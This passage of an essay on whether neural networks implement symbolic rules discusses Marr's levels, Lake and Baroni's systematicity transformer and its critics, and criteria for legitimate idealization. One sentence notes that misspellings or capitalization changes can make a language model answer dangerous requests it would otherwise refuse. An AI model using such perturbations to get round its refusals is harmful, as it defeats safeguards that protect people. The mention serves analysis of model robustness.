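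Researchers can now test part of this dispute, at least in artificial networks. In the network that learned the same-relation task, the check on the first pair exists, like one of Ptolemy's planets, but as a direction across many units, which earlier theorists did not expect. The carry in a network that adds by rotating angles is more like caloric, because researchers found nothing inside that network that behaves like a carry, even though schoolbook addition predicts its answers correctly. We therefore have to ask Stich's question separately for each network and each symbol.

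### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use Marr's levels of analysis to avoid the choice. They keep symbolic systems such as grammar and logic as descriptions of the problems minds have to solve. But they doubt that minds solve those problems by manipulating symbols, and they expect neural networks to better explain the process.

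They argue partly that networks now do much of what once seemed to require symbols. About 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and language models mostly follow the rules of syntax in such sentences. They also argue that people depart from the symbolic ideal too. World knowledge interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. In some tasks, networks trained to combine rules match people's varied answers better than purely symbolic models do, because the people take shortcuts too.

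Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks are still less systematic than people. A misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. They suggest that limited memory may excuse at least some failures on long inputs, as it excuses people's failures on deeply nested sentences.

If a symbolic description applies only to the problem, a network's failures can't refute it, but it also makes no claim about the network. Addition is the right description of the task even for a network that gets every sum wrong. To make it a claim about the network, we have to add how closely the network approximates addition, and over what range. Griffiths and colleagues leave open how networks work internally. They say networks might turn out to implement traditional symbolic systems, or to be so different that theories of thinking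 no longer include symbols, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

Idealizing the problem also makes it harder to say what the algorithm is. In Marr's scheme, the algorithm computes the function that the top level specifies. But if that function is an idealization, an algorithm that computes it exactly does not compute what the network does. Smolensky noticed this and said that Marr's scheme would have to allow algorithms that only approximate the function.

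An idealization can be a fair account of what a system computes but a wrong account of how it does so. A cash register with room for eight digits goes through the steps of addition, so imagining more digits idealizes both the steps and the function. We can say that the circuit network computes the laws of circuits, given enough time, but it contains no procedure that applies Ohm's law and then moves on to the next law. More time makes its answers exact without making it work by rules.

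### A network said to have met the challenge

In 2023 Brenden Lake, one of Griffiths's co-authors, and Marco Baroni reported that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with a transformer that combines words systematically. The task uses small artificial languages. In one, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "show the previous disc three times", so "fep blicket" means three red discs. The transformer receives a list of phrases with their translations and one new phrase to translate. It was trained on many such languages, and its weights stay fixed when it is given a new one.

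Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the version of the network that its makers had described as perfectly systematic. They began with rules the network already handled well, generated 100 new phrases, and tried each phrase with every pairing of words and colours. The network translated 51 of the phrases correctly for every pairing, 24 for only some pairings, and 25 for none.

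One phrase has the form "A surround B after B thrice", where A and B are colours. "Surround" puts a disc of the first colour on each side of the second, "thrice" repeats a disc three times, and "after" swaps the two halves, so the answer is B B B A B A. The network gave this answer for 46 per cent of the colour pairings, or 64 per cent when the examples were shuffled. An unintended reading of the phrase would raise these figures to 70 and 86 per cent. Yet the network could translate "B surround B after B thrice". Its accuracy also depended on the colour of B. With the examples in their usual order, it was 62 per cent for green and 16 per cent for yellow.

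They then changed the rules slightly. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for repeating a disc two to eight times, though it did worse with the higher numbers, which had been rarer in training. It could not learn a word for showing a disc once or nine times. For such words it failed even to copy a translation already in its list of examples.

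A limit on length might explain the failure at nine, but it would not explain why a network that can show a disc three times fails to show it once. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks on data with no operation that produced four discs. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, even though the data included shorter and longer results. Nobody has given people the same tests, but Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not show these gaps.

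They also argue that perfect translations would not have met the challenge. In a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is a relation such as "saw", a mind could understand every sentence by storing a list of four meanings. But if every speaker understood exactly these four, the list would not explain why nobody understands only three. A mind that builds sentences out of names and a relation gets all four automatically, and it would need an extra rule to leave one out.

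Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted this sort of explanation of why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They had always accepted that a network could behave systematically. The retrained networks illustrate what was missing from Lake and Baroni's answer. These networks had the same design and nearly the same training as the original but different gaps, so the design does not ensure systematic behaviour.

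Training might still partly explain why most people think systematically. Griffiths and colleagues point out that symbolic systems are a large part of human experience, which could have this effect. That would not explain why unsystematic minds are impossible, if they are. Some critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people are less systematic than the argument assumes, in which case there is less to explain.

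### When is an idealization legitimate?

A device that always outputs 0 adds correctly as long as we only ask it for 0 + 0. Someone could call it an adder with a narrow range and blame every other answer on unfavourable conditions. If the defence works for this device, it works for anything. Idealization is a serious reply to a failed test only if some systems don't qualify for it, and four conditions seem reasonable:

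- We can state the range in advance, without reading it off the errors.
- The mechanism explains why the description fails outside the range, and in what way.
- Correct performance returns when we lift the limit and leave the rest of the system alone.
- The description, together with its limit, predicts new results better than its rivals do.

The circuit network meets all of them. Its range is well-posed problems that it has enough time to solve, and its designers could prove this from the harmony function. The same function explains what the network does with contradictory questions. When the network fails because it had too little time, more time restores the right answer without any change to the connections. If the network had memorized a list of questions and answers, we would not expect extra time to help.

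Lake and Baroni's network does worse. We could have stated a range in advance, since it matches the numbers of repetitions in the training data. But if the network had a general rule for repeating discs, its memory and precision would not explain why leaving four repetitions out of the training data creates a gap at four. The rival hypothesis, that the network learned a separate response for each number, predicts that gap.

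The condition about lifting the limit needs care, because we can make almost any failing system succeed by changing it enough. Smolensky lists several ways in which a network's soft preferences can approach hard rules, including more time to settle, more units, and stored patterns that overlap less. Adding units gives us a different network, while allowing more time does not. A table of memorized sums also approaches perfect addition as we add entries, but nobody would conclude that the small table had been using a general method. So the limit has to be something separate from the rule, such as time, memory or numerical precision, that we can change without changing the rule.

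A description that meets these conditions can still be useful even if we understand the mechanism well enough to predict everything from it, including where the rule fails. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, another of the commentators in 1988, gave a reason. The gas laws are less exact than the laws that govern individual molecules, but they hold for a great many different arrangements of molecules, and for many purposes they are the laws that matter. Similarly, a one-line calculation with Ohm's law predicts the circuit network's answer to any well-posed question about current, whichever of countless sequences of random switches the network goes through to reach it.

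### The truncated adder and the attention head

The truncated adder meets some of the conditions as a schoolbook adder under a limit. We can say in advance that it will be right unless a carry has to pass through three or more columns. The three-column limit then explains every error, down to the digits. The adder even approaches perfection as we relax the limit. If it looked back *k* columns instead of three, its probability of getting a random *n*-digit sum wrong would be at most

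$$0.45\,(n-k)\times 10^{-k}$$

Raising *k* from 3 to 6 would reduce the error rate on thousand-digit sums from about 36 per cent to less than 0.05 per cent.

But more time, memory or precision would not help the truncated adder, because it would still look back three columns. We would have to rewrite the rule to change *k*. The descriptions "schoolbook addition with a three-column limit" and "truncated addition" also predict the same answers.

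The schoolbook description is less accurate about the steps inside the device. The two adders give different answers after the carry swap on 457 + 248, even though the truncated adder gets every ordinary three-digit sum right. Schoolbook addition therefore misdescribes how the device works on short sums as well as long ones. It is still fair to say the device computes addition nearly all the time, which may be all an engineer who wants a fast circuit needs to know.

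An attention head that always scores the correct item higher than the rest by the same margin is a better candidate for a symbolic description that holds within limits. The softmax formula explains why the head fails on longer lists, and it lets us calculate in advance from the margin how long a list the head can handle. Lowering the temperature restores the correct item's share of attention without changing any learned weight. Since the margin is fixed, failure should depend on how many items the list has, whereas a head that had memorized particular lists would fail depending on which items they contained.

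Saying that the head picks the item with the highest score is therefore a legitimate idealization, mathematically similar to the one for the circuit network. The exponential that turns scores into attention weights also turns harmony into probabilities. In both cases, the weight or probability of the favoured option approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero.

However, the description covers only how a head chooses among scores. Lowering the temperature did little to help the head that Veličković and colleagues trained to find the largest item, and on large sets that head sometimes gave a wrong item the highest score. Such a head may well pick the highest-scoring item, within limits we can calculate. But "it finds the largest item" is also a claim about how the head assigns scores, and a scoring error counts against that claim because the spreading of attention cannot account for it.
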